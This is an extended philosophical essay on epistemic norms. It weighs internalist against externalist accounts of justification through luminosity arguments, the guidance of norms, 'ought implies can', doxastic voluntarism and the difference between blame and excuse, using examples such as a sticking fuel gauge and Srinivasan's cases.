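Suppose that someone believes she feels cold only when she is more than 0.8 confident of it, and that she does feel cold only when her feeling of cold is above 30 freezons. At one moment her confidence is 0.801 and her feeling is 30.1 freezons. Slightly later they are 0.799 and 29.9, so she stops believing that she feels cold just as she stops feeling cold. Williamson's requirement implies that her last belief was not knowledge. Berker finds this hard to accept, since her confidence tracks her feeling perfectly. We would be willing to rely on a warning light that changed colour gradually in the same way as a room got too hot.

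Srinivasan defends the stricter requirement, but Berker's example makes it look too strict, and I think Williamson's argument does not refute someone who believes in a tight enough link. This helps internalists less than it seems to, because to follow a norm, a person has to know when its condition fails as well as when it holds. *Anti-luminosity* also criticizes Williamson's argument about feeling cold, but it gives a simple refutation of the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. Berker's own numbers show why that claim is implausible. To know that she no longer feels cold, the woman must believe that she doesn't, so her confidence that she feels cold must be below 0.2. If she warms at a steady rate, her confidence takes more than three and a half hours to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Throughout that time she does not feel cold, but she does not yet believe this.

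The link may also provide the wrong kind of knowledge. Phillips (2024), in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*, considers the view that an experience can itself be part of our knowledge of what that experience is like. He argues that a person could have such knowledge without grasping anything it implied or ruled out. It is hard to see how she could use it to work out which norm applied to her.

Finally, someone who defends luminosity this way needs a separate link for every condition that appears in an internalist norm. Berker says internalists find it extremely plausible that a person who has inquired as far as possible cannot be wrong about what it is rational for her to believe. But Goldman's example of the axioms and the theorem suggests that she can be. If rationality depends on what her evidence implies or makes probable, she can be wrong about what is rational much more easily than about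 whether she feels cold.

Srinivasan also draws on psychology, citing Alison Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Eric Schwitzgebel, who have argued from experimental work that people can be mistaken about their own minds even when they reflect at length in good conditions. Schwitzgebel also argues that people know their own imagery, emotions and tactile experiences less well than they know the things around them. Srinivasan adds that she sometimes cannot tell, after careful thought, whether she is angry or merely annoyed, or whether she believes something or is agnostic. She always knows that she feels *like this*, but she may not know which concept fits the feeling. This uncertainty makes norms hard to apply, because they are stated using such concepts.

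### Why no norm is lucid

A condition is transparent if a person is always in a position to know whether or not she is in it. A norm is lucid if a competent agent who knows it can always know which of the acts available to her comply. Srinivasan's argument from one to the other is short:

1. No condition is transparent, apart perhaps from trivial ones.
2. Whether an act complies with a norm depends on whether the norm's triggering condition holds.
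3. So for any norm, a competent person who knows it may be unable to know whether its condition holds.
4. In that situation, she cannot know of every available act whether it complies.
5. So no norm is lucid.

An internalist might replace the norm "believe the reading if and only if the gauge is sound" with "believe that the tank is more than half full if and only if the needle looks past halfway". The new condition is much easier to detect, but if the needle is very close to the mark, the reasoner may not know whether it looks past the mark or level with it. The norm "believe what is probable on your evidence" raises the same problem, because a person may not know exactly what her evidence is or how much it supports.

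Srinivasan thinks there is no act that people can always tell they are performing. Someone who cannot tell whether she believes a claim or is agnostic about it, for example, cannot tell whether she is obeying the rule "always suspend judgment", even though that rule has no condition.

The argument also applies to decision procedures. People following a rule of thumb such as keeping promises sometimes cannot tell whether what they said was a promise. Srinivasan therefore charges that the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure risks being unprincipled. If a norm is a mere criterion whenever people may be unable to apply it, then every decision procedure is a mere criterion.

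In a note, she allows that the distinction might still hold as a matter of degree, since people can apply some norms in more situations than others, or in more important ones. There may even be a sharp line between other norms and what she calls opaque norms, whose requirements nobody is ever in a position to know. For the reasoner with the gauge, the soundness norm is opaque until the mechanic arrives, while the norm about how the needle looks is usually easy to apply. That difference seems enough to justify the distinction for practical purposes.

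Internalists could also require only that a person be in a position to believe with justification, rather than know, that a norm's condition holds. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if anyone in it is in a position to believe with justification that she is. Even if Williamson has shown that feeling cold is not luminous, it could still be lustrous for all his argument shows, because a justified belief can be false. The woman may be justified in believing that she feels cold at one moment even if she has stopped feeling cold by the next. But she may also still be justified in believing it just after she stops feeling cold. A norm with a lustrous condition could therefore lead a careful person to violate it, which is the same objection internalists raised against externalist norms.

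### Places at the table

People often follow rules even though they cannot always know what the rules require. Srinivasan gives the example of a norm to set one more place at the Seder, the Passover meal, than there will be guests. A host sometimes cannot know how many places this norm requires, because a guest may fail to turn up or an unexpected one may arrive. Yet it would be odd to say that the norm cannot guide her, since she usually knows how many people are coming and lays the table accordingly.

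This leaves internalists with a dilemma. If a norm can guide people only if they can always tell what it requires, no norm guides them, and internalist norms are no better than externalist ones. If people only need to be able to tell often, many externalist norms can guide them too. For example, people often know that their eyesight is reliable in good light, so they can often tell whether a perceptual belief meets a reliabilist norm.

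Internalists could say that a norm has to be usable in the situations that matter most. Srinivasan admits that reliabilism does badly if these are situations in which someone has misleading evidence, or none, about her own reliability, as with Norman the clairvoyant and the demon's victim. But philosophers invented those cases to hide external facts from the believer. An externalist could just as well choose cases in which prejudice keeps a person from seeing what her evidence supports, and an internalist norm would then fail. Both sides need an independent reason for their choice of test cases.

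Srinivasan also doubts that a norm must be usable even some of the time to guide people. Consider the rule that someone with a lottery ticket should buy a Ferrari today if and only if the ticket will win tomorrow. No ticket-holder knows whether buying the car would comply, so the rule is opaque. But in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a ticket-holder who does not buy the car has a 99.9% chance of complying, and it seems natural to say that the rule guides her to keep her money. Srinivasan suggests that a norm can guide people if it has some non-arbitrary relationship to another norm that they can apply, in this case "do not buy a Ferrari", but she leaves open which relationships count.

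It would be better to require that the usable norm be the best bet given the original norm's purpose than to require that it recommend whatever is most likely to comply with the original norm. Jill's choice between the three drugs shows that the second requirement can't be right in general. Under the first, the soundness norm could guide the reasoner indirectly, through the policy of believing the reading every day, which complies with the norm on 90% of days. But she would need to know roughly how often the gauge sticks, just as the ticket-holder needs to know roughly how many tickets there are. This guidance is much looser than acting because one knows that the norm's condition holds.

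### Hughes and the frequency of failure

An internalist can concede all this and say that internalist norms still guide people more often. Srinivasan accepts that this would be an advantage, but the reply makes the objection to externalism a matter of degree. Whether the advantage exists is partly an empirical question. If Schwitzgebel is right that people know their surroundings better than their own experiences, some externalist norms may guide them more often than internalist ones do.

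Hughes uses his point about undetectable bias to argue that people cannot always tell whether they meet a norm requiring rationality, any more than they can with one requiring truth. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña have called it extremely radical to suppose that everyone is irrational several times a day. Hughes thinks several times a day is far too low. If a person believes whatever she is disposed to take for granted in reasoning and acting, she has billions of beliefs, and thousands of them change every second as she walks down the street. At 1,000 changes a second, a bias affecting only one change in 1,000 would give her a new irrational belief every second.

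Internalists might hope to avoid this by basing norms on how things seem to a person. Hughes asks what they would say about someone who believes something out of prejudice. If it seems true to him, his prejudice has produced what these internalists count as evidence, so they must say it supports his belief. If it does not really seem true to him, he is wrong about how things seem to him, so seemings are not especially easy to detect. I think this is hard for internalists to answer.

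Hughes then introduces Blixa, an imaginary man who is highly prone to bias and cannot detect it by introspection, however carefully he examines his beliefs. A norm of rationality will therefore very often fail to guide him. Hughes argues that we cannot dismiss Blixa as abnormal, because the most basic norms of belief should apply to every possible thinker, including brains in vats and victims of demons. If we have to count guidance failures across infinitely many possible thinkers, many of them like Blixa, it is unclear how we could compare the totals.

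This is a good argument against using the frequency of guidance to decide which norm is most basic, but it is less convincing about choosing rules for actual people. The rules of long division apply to everybody, but a teacher can still ask how often her own pupils get them right. The psychological evidence does not settle the comparison either, because it shows that hidden bias is common, but not that people fail to notice their irrational beliefs as often as their false ones. Hughes acknowledges that such frequencies are hard to establish.

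### Schoenfield's lanterns

Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, defends a moderate internalism that does not depend on any special access to our own minds. She points out that internalists cannot set experiences apart just by saying that people *usually* know what their experiences are like, because people also usually know what medium-sized objects seen in good light are like. Adding that people know their experiences through a special capacity, introspection, doesn't help. People also have a special capacity for recognizing faces, and nobody thinks justification depends only on facts about faces. She thinks internal conditions matter because of their place in the causal chain between the world and a person's beliefs.

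In her example, Paul Revere plans to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. One of his friends suggests that the British might use decoys, and the group begins to doubt the plan. John Hancock sees no reason for doubt because, he says, the plan depends on how the British are actually coming, not on how they appear to be coming. The others should reply that, if Revere adopts the plan, he will in practice light the lanterns according to how the British appear to be coming. They should therefore judge the plan by the results of acting on appearances, which will be bad if decoys are likely.

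Schoenfield's general argument has two parts. The first is that if the purpose of planning is to get good results, people should adopt a plan only if they expect good results from what they will end up doing. The second, which she bases on Ralph Wedgwood's analysis of following rules, is that whatever plan people adopt, they will end up following some version of it with internal conditions. A cook who plans to add salt when the water boils adds it because she believes the water is boiling, and she believes this because it looks that way to her. How the water looks to her therefore predicts when she will add the salt better than whether it is boiling does.

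The gauge shows what difference this makes. Someone who adopts the soundness norm will presumably believe the reading every day, since she never sees anything wrong. On the scoring used earlier, her daily averages would be:

| | Gauge sticks on 10% of days | Gauge sticks on 50% of days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Soundness norm, followed exactly | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| What she would actually do | 0.62 | −0.10 |

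With the worse gauge, the norm would earn points if she could follow it exactly, but she will lose points if she tries.

Schoenfield concludes that externalism offers no practical advantage against scepticism. Suppose one person plans to believe a wall is red if and only if she would thereby know it is, and another plans to believe it if and only if it looks red and nothing suggests otherwise. They will form the same beliefs about the same walls. Each can expect good results from her plan only if she thinks in advance that walls that look red usually are red.

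Schoenfield does not claim that all plans should mention only internal conditions. Karl Schafer has argued that they should, because plans should not require people to distinguish between situations they cannot tell apart. Schoenfield replies that if people must *always* be able to tell the situations apart, we can't even plan to go shopping when there is no milk in the fridge, because a hologram of milk might fool us. We also couldn't plan to go when there *appears* to be no milk, unless appearances are luminous. If people need only *usually* be able to tell the situations apart, the plan about milk is fine.

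Schoenfield's argument gives internal conditions an important role without assuming luminosity, but it fits Goldman's externalism at least as well. Revere acts on appearances, and how well his plan works depends on how often appearances match the route the British take. A belief can also result from a condition that the believer would not recognize. If Blixa plans to believe what his evidence supports, we should expect him to believe whatever his evidence and prejudices together incline him to believe. Schoenfield admits that her argument relies on ordinary psychology, which could turn out to be wrong. Someone who learned that he was like Blixa could use her test to reject the plan, even if he could never tell when a particular prejudice was influencing him.

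### Bradley's Uber-norm

Bradley accepts that no nontrivial mental condition is always detectable, but denies that this defeats internalism. He argues that in every situation there may be some internal norm that can guide a person, even though no single norm can guide everyone in every situation. Similarly, every mountain may have been climbed by someone, even though no one has climbed them all.

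His toy example is the norm that a person ought to dance if she is cold. Someone who is only just cold may not know that she is, in which case this norm cannot guide her. But she may know that she is not hot, and then she can follow the weaker norm that a person may dance if she is not hot. Someone who is very cold can follow the original norm.

This shows that guidance is nearly always available, but it may be about the wrong thing. If the person who is just barely cold ought to dance, the weaker norm does not require her to. She could comply with it by sitting still, and she would then violate the stronger norm.

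Bradley's further proposal, which he calls the Uber-norm, avoids this problem by making what a person ought to do depend only on evidence accessible to her. It contains an instruction of the form "if the total evidence you know you have is this, do that" for every possible body of accessible evidence. Everyone is always in one of these situations, so some instruction always applies. The Uber-norm looks much like Goldman's complete decision principle.

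Bradley argues that some instruction applies even to someone who does not know what her total evidence is. If a woman is very cold but knows only that she is cold, the instruction for people whose total known evidence is that they are cold applies to her. This requires that she know she is cold and that she know nothing stronger, but not that she know that she knows nothing stronger. If someone knows nothing at all, the instruction for people with no evidence applies.

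A more serious objection is that the woman may not know which instruction applies to her. Bradley accepts this but thinks she can still follow the right one. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, does the right thing by not turning in an escaped slave, although he believes he ought to. Someone looking at a dial may be able to say only that the pointer is between 52 and 54, but still reach straight for 53. Bradley suggests that in each case the person responds to facts they know at most implicitly, and that this is enough for guidance.

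This view of guidance is plausible, but it gives up much of what made internal conditions special. Internalists had objected that people cannot follow a reliabilist norm unless they know whether its condition holds. If a person can follow an instruction without knowing that it applies to her, an externalist can say the same about conditions in the world that people reliably respond to, such as whether the light is good. Bradley suggests that internal states are special because they are better integrated with the systems that control behaviour. That may be true, but integration comes in degrees. He also admits that these considerations favour mentalism over accessibilism, the stronger form of internalism he set out to defend.

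Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raises the related difficulty that a person to whom something seems true may be unable to distinguish her situation from a very similar one in which it does not seem true. Bradley replies that a norm with a less specific condition, such as its seeming that either this or something else is true, will guide her. If she cannot tell whether even that condition holds, he adds, she will need a still weaker one. But weaker conditions tend to support weaker conclusions. "The needle looks past halfway" supports a belief about the tank, but "the needle looks past halfway or close to it" may support only suspending judgment.

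### How bad the mistakes are

Counting how often people fail to detect a norm's conditions doesn't show how much each failure matters. Williamson's argument is about borderline cases, where a condition barely holds or barely fails. Suppose the norm is "believe whatever your evidence makes more than 75% probable", with the same scores as before. If the evidence makes a proposition 74.9% probable and a person cannot tell this from 75.1%, she may believe it when she should suspend judgment, for an expected loss of 0.004 points. If she believes the reading on a day when the gauge is stuck, her expected loss is a full point, 250 times as much. Someone could therefore accept Williamson's whole argument and still prefer internalist norms, because mistakes in borderline cases like this one are so small.

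Bias is a greater threat to that preference, because its effects can be large. If the evidence makes a proposition 50% probable and wishful thinking makes it look 80% probable to her, she will believe it and can expect to lose a full point, just as on a stuck day. She may also have no more warning than she gets from the stuck needle. With bias, the comparison between internal and external conditions depends on how common such large errors are, and we can't learn that from the series of moments from dawn to noon.

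Whether a norm's conditions can be detected also depends on what a person can do to check. The demon's victim can usually tell how things look to her but can never find out that her senses are unreliable, so an internalist norm has a clear advantage in her case. In more ordinary circumstances, an externalist norm can have the advantage. A person who doubts the gauge can put a dipstick in the tank, but if she wonders whether hope has affected her judgment of the evidence, she may have to compare years of her past judgments with what happened.

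## Ought, can and blame in the evaluation of belief

On a day when the gauge has stuck, the soundness norm requires the reasoner to suspend judgment. She has no sign that it has stuck, so it seems unfair to say that she ought to suspend. People who raise this objection often appeal to the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Its epistemic version is that a reasoner ought to hold an attitude, such as belief or suspension of judgment, only if she can. Whether this rules out the soundness norm depends on what "can" means.

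### Four meanings of "can"

If "can" means only logical possibility, the principle excludes very few norms. It would rule out a norm that required someone both to believe and not to believe that the tank is more than half full, but not one that required suspending judgment on a stuck day, since that involves no contradiction.

"Can" often means that something is under a person's voluntary control, as raising an arm usually is. This sense of "can" gives no reason to prefer one norm to the other. If people can suspend judgment at will, the reasoner can do so as easily on a stuck day as on any other, and if they can't, she can't follow the needle norm at will either.

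People sometimes can't do something because it takes more calculation than they can manage, as with the man with the page of statistics. The soundness norm requires no calculation, but norms that internalists favour, such as believing what one's evidence makes probable, may require a great deal.

"Can" may also imply knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but it is natural to say that she can't open the safe. In this sense the reasoner can't suspend judgment on just the stuck days, because she doesn't know which days those are. If she suspended judgment on a random tenth of days, she would comply with the soundness norm on 82% of days (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90% if she believed the needle every day.

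Only this knowledge requirement directly threatens externalist norms. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, describes how Frances Howard-Snyder used it against forms of consequentialism that judge acts by their actual results. She argued that people often don't know which act would have the best results, so they can't perform it, and so it is not true that they ought to. An externalist can reply that the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" requires only that a person be able to comply, not that she would know she was complying. Internalists also have a reason to avoid the stronger principle, because if no mental condition is always detectable, people sometimes can't knowingly comply with internalist norms either.

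### Alston's argument from lack of control

In 1988, William Alston used the principle in its voluntary-control sense to attack the idea that being justified is a matter of doing one's duty as a thinker. Oliveira, in *Evading the Doxastic Puzzle by Deflating Epistemic Normativity*, restates the problem as three claims that each seem true but apparently can't all be:

1. It is sometimes true that a person ought to believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgment about it.
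2. If a person has no effective control over whether she does something, it is false that she ought to do it.
3. Nobody ever has effective control over what she believes, disbelieves or suspends judgment about.

Alston argues from claims like 2 and 3 to the denial of 1. He needs only a weaker form of 3, that people have too little control over their beliefs for talk of duty to cover the ones we ordinarily evaluate. The Harvard course notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) describe how he defended this weaker claim for several kinds of control.

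People have basic control over things they can just do, such as raising an arm. Nobody can just decide to believe an obvious falsehood, for example that she is at the bottom of the sea. Alston inferred that people also lack basic control over believing obvious truths, because such control would require the ability to believe the opposite. This does not follow, because controlling whether you believe something requires only the ability not to believe it, which you could exercise by suspending judgment. Alston's conclusion may still be true, since few people could suspend judgment at will about whether they have hands.

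We do other things, like opening a door, right away by doing something else. The counterpart for belief would be to look for more evidence or think longer. Alston allowed that this can affect what people believe about difficult questions, but it doesn't let them choose the answer. People can control still other things, such as their weight, only over months. Someone who wanted to acquire a belief might seek out people who hold it, avoid contrary evidence, or try hypnosis. Alston thought such efforts fail too often to count as control.

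Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible in principle, because to believe something is to take it to be true. If people could believe at will, they could presumably know of some particular belief that they had adopted it at will, and therefore regardless of whether it was true. But nobody can see a belief of hers that way and still hold it on that basis. The Harvard notes question the assumption that a person with an ability must be able to recognize particular cases of using it. People know they can forget things, although nobody can know of a particular fact that she has forgotten it and still doesn't remember it. Williams could answer that people don't forget things on purpose.

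Richard Feldman, an internalist (not the Fred Feldman who discussed cases like Jill's), found an exception to claim 3. If someone offers you money to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can switch them on, and you will then believe it. But the exception covers only beliefs about facts you can change, so it does not affect most of Alston's argument.

Alston also considered whether duties might apply to belief indirectly, as duties to gather evidence or to guard against gossip. A person would then be unjustified in a belief she held only because she had neglected such a duty. He rejected this too, because a person can fulfil all these duties and still have no good route to the truth, like the man raised to treat his tribe's traditions as authoritative. The Harvard notes reply that this shows at most that justification can't be both the fulfilment of duty and a good connection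 to the truth, so a defender of the duty view could drop the second requirement.

### Duties that do not require control

Feldman's main reply was to reject claim 2. Some duties come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly and parents ought to look after their children, even if they are unable to. Feldman thought that people also have a role as believers, although they never chose it, and that they ought to perform it well whether or not they can. In *Modest deontologism in epistemology* (2008), he describes a kind of control that people typically have over ordinary actions but not over beliefs, so his case does not depend on our being able to choose what we believe.

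The reply explains how a claim about what someone ought to believe can be true without voluntary control, but duties of this kind serve as criteria for judging how well someone is doing. A teacher who can't explain things clearly learns from the duty Feldman describes that she is doing badly, but not how to do better. Hilary Kornblith added that the standards for a role have to take some account of human abilities. We don't expect teachers to read their pupils' minds, for example. So what people in general can do may still limit the duties of a role.

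Chuard and Southwood (2009), in *Epistemic norms without voluntary control*, keep a link between "ought" and "can" but deny that "can" must mean voluntary control. This is plausible for belief. A woman who hears rain on the roof can come to believe that it is raining, and give up the belief when she sees a neighbour's sprinkler, without choosing to do either. McHugh (2012), in *Epistemic Deontology and Voluntariness*, likewise argues that belief is not voluntary and that answering Alston doesn't require it to be. His *Attitudinal Control* describes the control we exercise when we revise our beliefs directly for reasons. He thinks we control our intentions in the same way, which would make belief less unusual than Alston's argument suggests.

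The principle "reason implies can" also favors this sense of "can". It holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she can do it, and according to the Harvard notes, the motives for "ought implies can" seem to support it equally. If "can" meant "can at will", the principle would imply that nobody ever has a reason to believe anything. The sound of rain, for example, would not be a reason to believe that it is raining, which is absurd.

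These replies help internalists more than externalists. The reasoner can respond to the needle and to the mechanic's report, so she has the relevant kind of control over whether she follows norms about them. But on a day when the needle is stuck, she has no available reason to suspend judgment. If "ought" implies the ability to respond to reasons one has, it excludes the soundness norm for much the same reason as the principle that requires knowledge does.

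### Consistency beyond anyone's reach

Côté-Bouchard (2019), in *"Ought" implies "can" against epistemic deontologism*, argues that the principle would conflict with epistemic duties even without the premise that belief is involuntary. Such a conflict could arise over logical consistency. Many philosophers hold that people ought not to have inconsistent beliefs, but a person may be unable to find out whether her beliefs are consistent, even if she is willing to revise them.

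In the 1980s, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how hard the task could be. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to draw up a truth table, with a line for every combination of truth and falsity, and to look for a line on which all the beliefs are true. With 138 logically independent beliefs, the number of lines is

2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. The whole table would take it

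3.5 × 10⁴¹ × 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ seconds

or roughly 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Each additional belief doubles the time. There are often much faster methods than truth tables, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak concluded that a rational person needs to remove only some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs.

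It is tempting to reply that consistency is still an ideal, which people should approach as closely as they can. The ideal set of beliefs is certainly consistent, since it contains only truths. But a move towards consistency is not always an improvement. Suppose that a historian has 138 beliefs about a period and that each is 95% likely to be true. With the scores used earlier (1 point for a true belief, −3 for a false one), her expected total is

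138 × (4 × 0.95 − 3) = 110.4

If the errors are independent, the chance that she is right every time is 0.95¹³⁸, or about 1 in 1,200. So she should also believe that at least one of the 138 is false, which gives her an inconsistent set of 139 beliefs with an expected score of about 111.4. She could make the set consistent by giving up all her beliefs about the period, but then she would score 0. She could instead give up only the belief that she has made a mistake, but that is the one she has most reason to be sure of.

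This is a version of the preface paradox, named after authors who apologize in a preface for the errors that must remain in their books. It suggests that the time it takes to check is not the only problem with advising people to be consistent. Even a historian with unlimited time might do better to keep an inconsistent set of beliefs until she learned which one was false. A person who finds an inconsistency has a reason to investigate, because something must be wrong, but how much effort she should spend depends on what else she could do with the time. Designers of machines with limited computation have a standard, bounded optimality, that accounts for such tradeoffs.

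### Whether oughts must guide

Why think that "ought" implies "can" in the first place? R. M. Hare imagined a sailor whom a gale is driving towards the French coast. It makes no sense for him to deliberate about whether to land in France, since he will land there whatever he decides. Many philosophers conclude that an obligation to do the impossible would be pointless, because it could not guide anyone. Applied to moral obligations, the argument runs:

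1. Moral obligations can always guide the people who have them.
2. An obligation to do something impossible could not guide anyone.
3. So nobody has a moral obligation to do something impossible.

In *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, Hughes (2018) rejects the first premise. Suppose Asha ought to give a patient morphine if he is in extreme pain. His pain may be only just extreme, so that she has the obligation but is not in a position to know it. The obligation may still be real even though it can't guide her. If a person may have an obligation that can't guide her because she doesn't know about it, we can't reject another obligation merely because it can't guide her when she is unable to fulfil it.

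Some will reply that even an impossible obligation could guide someone who doesn't know it is impossible, by leading her to try. Hughes thinks defenders of the argument can resist this, because deliberating about whether to try differs from deliberating about whether to act. A man who knows he can't lift a boulder might still sensibly decide to try, to show a friend that nobody can.

His objection defeats the general argument but not Hare's observation that it is no use advising a person to do something she knows she can't do. This observation limits advice but doesn't affect the soundness norm as a criterion. If obligations can exist without guiding anyone, it might even be true that the reasoner ought to suspend judgment on stuck days.

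Perspectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on her knowledge or evidence. They rely on a more demanding version of "ought implies can", which says that if she ought to do something, she must be able to do it for the reasons why she ought to. If so, facts she doesn't know can't determine what she ought to do.

Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, reply that this argument fails to distinguish general from specific ability. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do it then. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that it is raining has only the general ability to take an umbrella because it is raining. The perspectivist needs "ought" to imply the specific ability, and Errol Lord defends this implication by saying that a person must always be able to get credit for doing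 what she ought.

Way and Whiting use "ought implies can" to argue against Lord. In their example, a doctor appears able to give a patient either drug A, which would cure a painful and fatal disease, or drug B, which would only relieve the pain. But she is unable to give A, for a reason she has no way of knowing. So it is not the case that she ought to give A, and since B is better than nothing, she ought to give B. But if she gives B while thinking that she could have saved the patient's life, she shows callous indifference and deserves no credit. So a person can't always get credit for doing what she ought to do. Lord can't avoid this conclusion by rejecting "ought implies can", because his own premise entails it.

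He might say that the doctor ought to try to give A. Way and Whiting answer that we can change the case so that she is unable even to try, as a loving parent may be unable to try to harm her child. This makes the example stranger, but the original case already raises a problem for defending internalism by appeal to "ought implies can". A person may have no access to whether she can do something, so the principle makes her obligations depend on hidden facts.

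### Different senses of "ought"

Bradley thinks both sides are right about some uses of "ought". In an example he takes from Peter Vranas, a student has a paper due at nine o'clock. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he hasn't started it because he went to the cinema, and asks what he should do. She tells him to hand in the paper by nine. He objects that he has no obligation to, because he can't.

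On Bradley's account, "ought" can express an ideal, give guidance, or assign blame, depending on the context. The professor's claim is true as a statement of the ideal, whatever the student is able to do. It is false as guidance, because in that sense "ought" implies "can". It is true as blame only because the student is at fault for being unable to comply. If he had spent the past month in a coma, he would still have fallen short of the ideal, but nobody could blame him.

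Bradley applies this to Alston. Even if a man could not have believed anything else, he may still have fallen short of what he ideally ought to have believed. So anyone who argues that he had no duty because he was unable to believe otherwise has to show that "ought" has the right sense throughout. Critics object that if the professor and the student use "ought" in different senses, they aren't really disagreeing. One of Bradley's several replies is that they may be disagreeing about which sense to use in the conversation. That seems to fit this quarrel, in which the student wants advice and the professor wants to hold him responsible.

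But distinguishing these senses does not settle what advice to give the reasoner with the gauge. She can suspend judgment today, so even in the guiding sense, "ought implies can" does not exclude "suspend judgment if the gauge is stuck". The advice is useless because she doesn't know whether it applies. Excluding it requires a separate principle that advice must depend on what its recipient can find out.

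Oliveira also tries to reconcile the three claims behind Alston's puzzle. When we say that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, we are evaluating it by a standard, even though clocks have no control over what they do. If claims about what people ought to believe are like this, they can be true even though belief is outside our control, and "ought implies can" can still hold for real demands on people. Oliveira accepts the consequence that evidence no longer gives people reasons for belief with the authority that moral reasons seem to have. This should not trouble an externalist like David Armstrong, who compared people who know things to accurate thermometers, but it will disappoint anyone who wanted a theory of justification to help people decide what to believe.

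### Violating a norm without blame

W. D. Ross held that the idea of an obligation strongly suggests that anyone who fails to fulfil it is blameworthy. Matthias Steup, an internalist, similarly describes a justified belief as one "for which the subject cannot justly be blamed". People who don't know about a norm or can't follow it may have an excuse, so Srinivasan considers a more careful version, which she calls the Alignment View. On this view, a competent person who knows a norm and violates it is blameworthy.

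In her counterexample, Fred knows that he ought to give his money to whichever of two charities is more effective. He researches them thoroughly, and all his evidence favours Charity B, although Charity A is in fact more effective. Fred gives to B and violates the norm, but it would be unfair to blame him. He controlled which charity he gave to, but not whether giving to it would violate the norm.

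A defender of the Alignment View might say that Fred's real duty was to follow his evidence, and that he did. But people can also be wrong about what their evidence supports without being careless. Srinivasan argues that since no norm is lucid, a competent person can violate any norm through bad luck, and so without being to blame. The internalist can still hope that blameless violations are rarer under norms about evidence, but this claim is weaker than the one Ross and Steup made.

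The norm "do whatever you would be blameworthy for not doing" might seem to be an exception, because anyone who violates it is automatically blameworthy. Srinivasan answers that such a person is to blame for violating some other norm that this one tacitly refers to. The norm would also be useless as advice, because someone who wants to know what to do would first have to know what she could be blamed for.

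People can also comply with a norm by luck and deserve no credit. If Fred had chosen Charity A out of meanness, thinking it less effective, he would have done what the norm required. Similarly, suppose the mechanic warns the reasoner that the gauge is stuck, then repairs it overnight without telling her. If she ignores the warning and believes the reading the next morning, she satisfies the soundness norm, but we can reasonably criticize her. Blame is also separate from the quality of advice. If she follows a bad policy because a usually careful engineer recommended it, she is blameless, but the policy is still bad.

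### Excuses and good dispositions

Externalists can use this separation to explain why the demon's victim seems to be doing nothing wrong. A driver who carefully backs out of a driveway and runs over a neighbour's dog has an excuse, but not a justification. Timothy Williamson applies the same distinction to belief. He thinks the basic norm is to believe only what one knows. We can derive two more norms from any such norm. The second is to be the kind of person who generally complies with the first, and the third is to do what such a person would do in one's situation. The demon's victim violates the basic norm, since her beliefs are false, but Williamson counts her as having an excuse because she complies with the third norm, believing what a person who generally complied with the basic norm would believe if deceived in the same way.

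"Excuse" seems a poor word for what the victim has. A man who believes nonsense because someone has drugged him also has an excuse, but the victim, unlike him, is reasoning well. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio accounts better for this difference by evaluating the dispositions that people's beliefs show. The victim trusts her senses when nothing suggests that they are misleading her, a disposition that gives people knowledge in ordinary circumstances. The drugged man's dispositions would serve him badly in almost any circumstances.

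This also explains some cases in which a person gets things right. *Radical Externalism* (Srinivasan 2020) describes Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. As part of a hoax, an assistant falsely tells her that it only looks red because of a hidden red light. Mary has no reason to suspect a hoax, but she ignores him and still believes that the sculpture is red. Most philosophers think that her belief is no longer justified. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that someone in such a case may still know, but unreasonably. People disposed to ignore apparent experts will often go wrong when the experts are right.

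Evaluating dispositions does not restore internalism, because how good a disposition is depends on the circumstances in which we judge it. A disposition to believe the needle is good where gauges seldom stick and bad where they often do. To judge the dispositions of the demon's victim, we have to imagine her in a world like ours. This resembles Goldman's appeal to normal worlds and raises similar questions about which worlds to count. But someone who accepts Lasonen-Aarnio's view can say something positive about how the victim reasons, which someone who relies only on excuses can't do.

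### The dinner party

The distinction between justification and excuse suggests a simple explanation of internalist intuitions. People who judge that the demon's victim is justified may really be noticing that she is blameless, and people who judge that Norman the clairvoyant is unjustified may be noticing that he is irresponsible. BonJour did call Norman's belief irresponsible. A 2013 study by Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar, which Srinivasan cites, offers some evidence for the first half of this explanation. People who scored higher on measures of empathy were more willing to call the beliefs of characters in sceptical stories justified.

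One of Srinivasan's own examples makes the second half harder to accept. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't point to anything he did and would say she "just knows". He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle cues in his behaviour, as she reliably does with other people.

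Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is clearly justified and uses the case against internalism. Like Norman, Nour has a reliable ability she doesn't know about and a conviction for which she can give no grounds. If our reaction to Norman were only a judgment about how responsibly he treats his own evidence, we should react to Nour in the same way. Yet it seems odd to say she ought not to have formed her belief. Excuses are for people who have done something wrong, so they don't explain her case.

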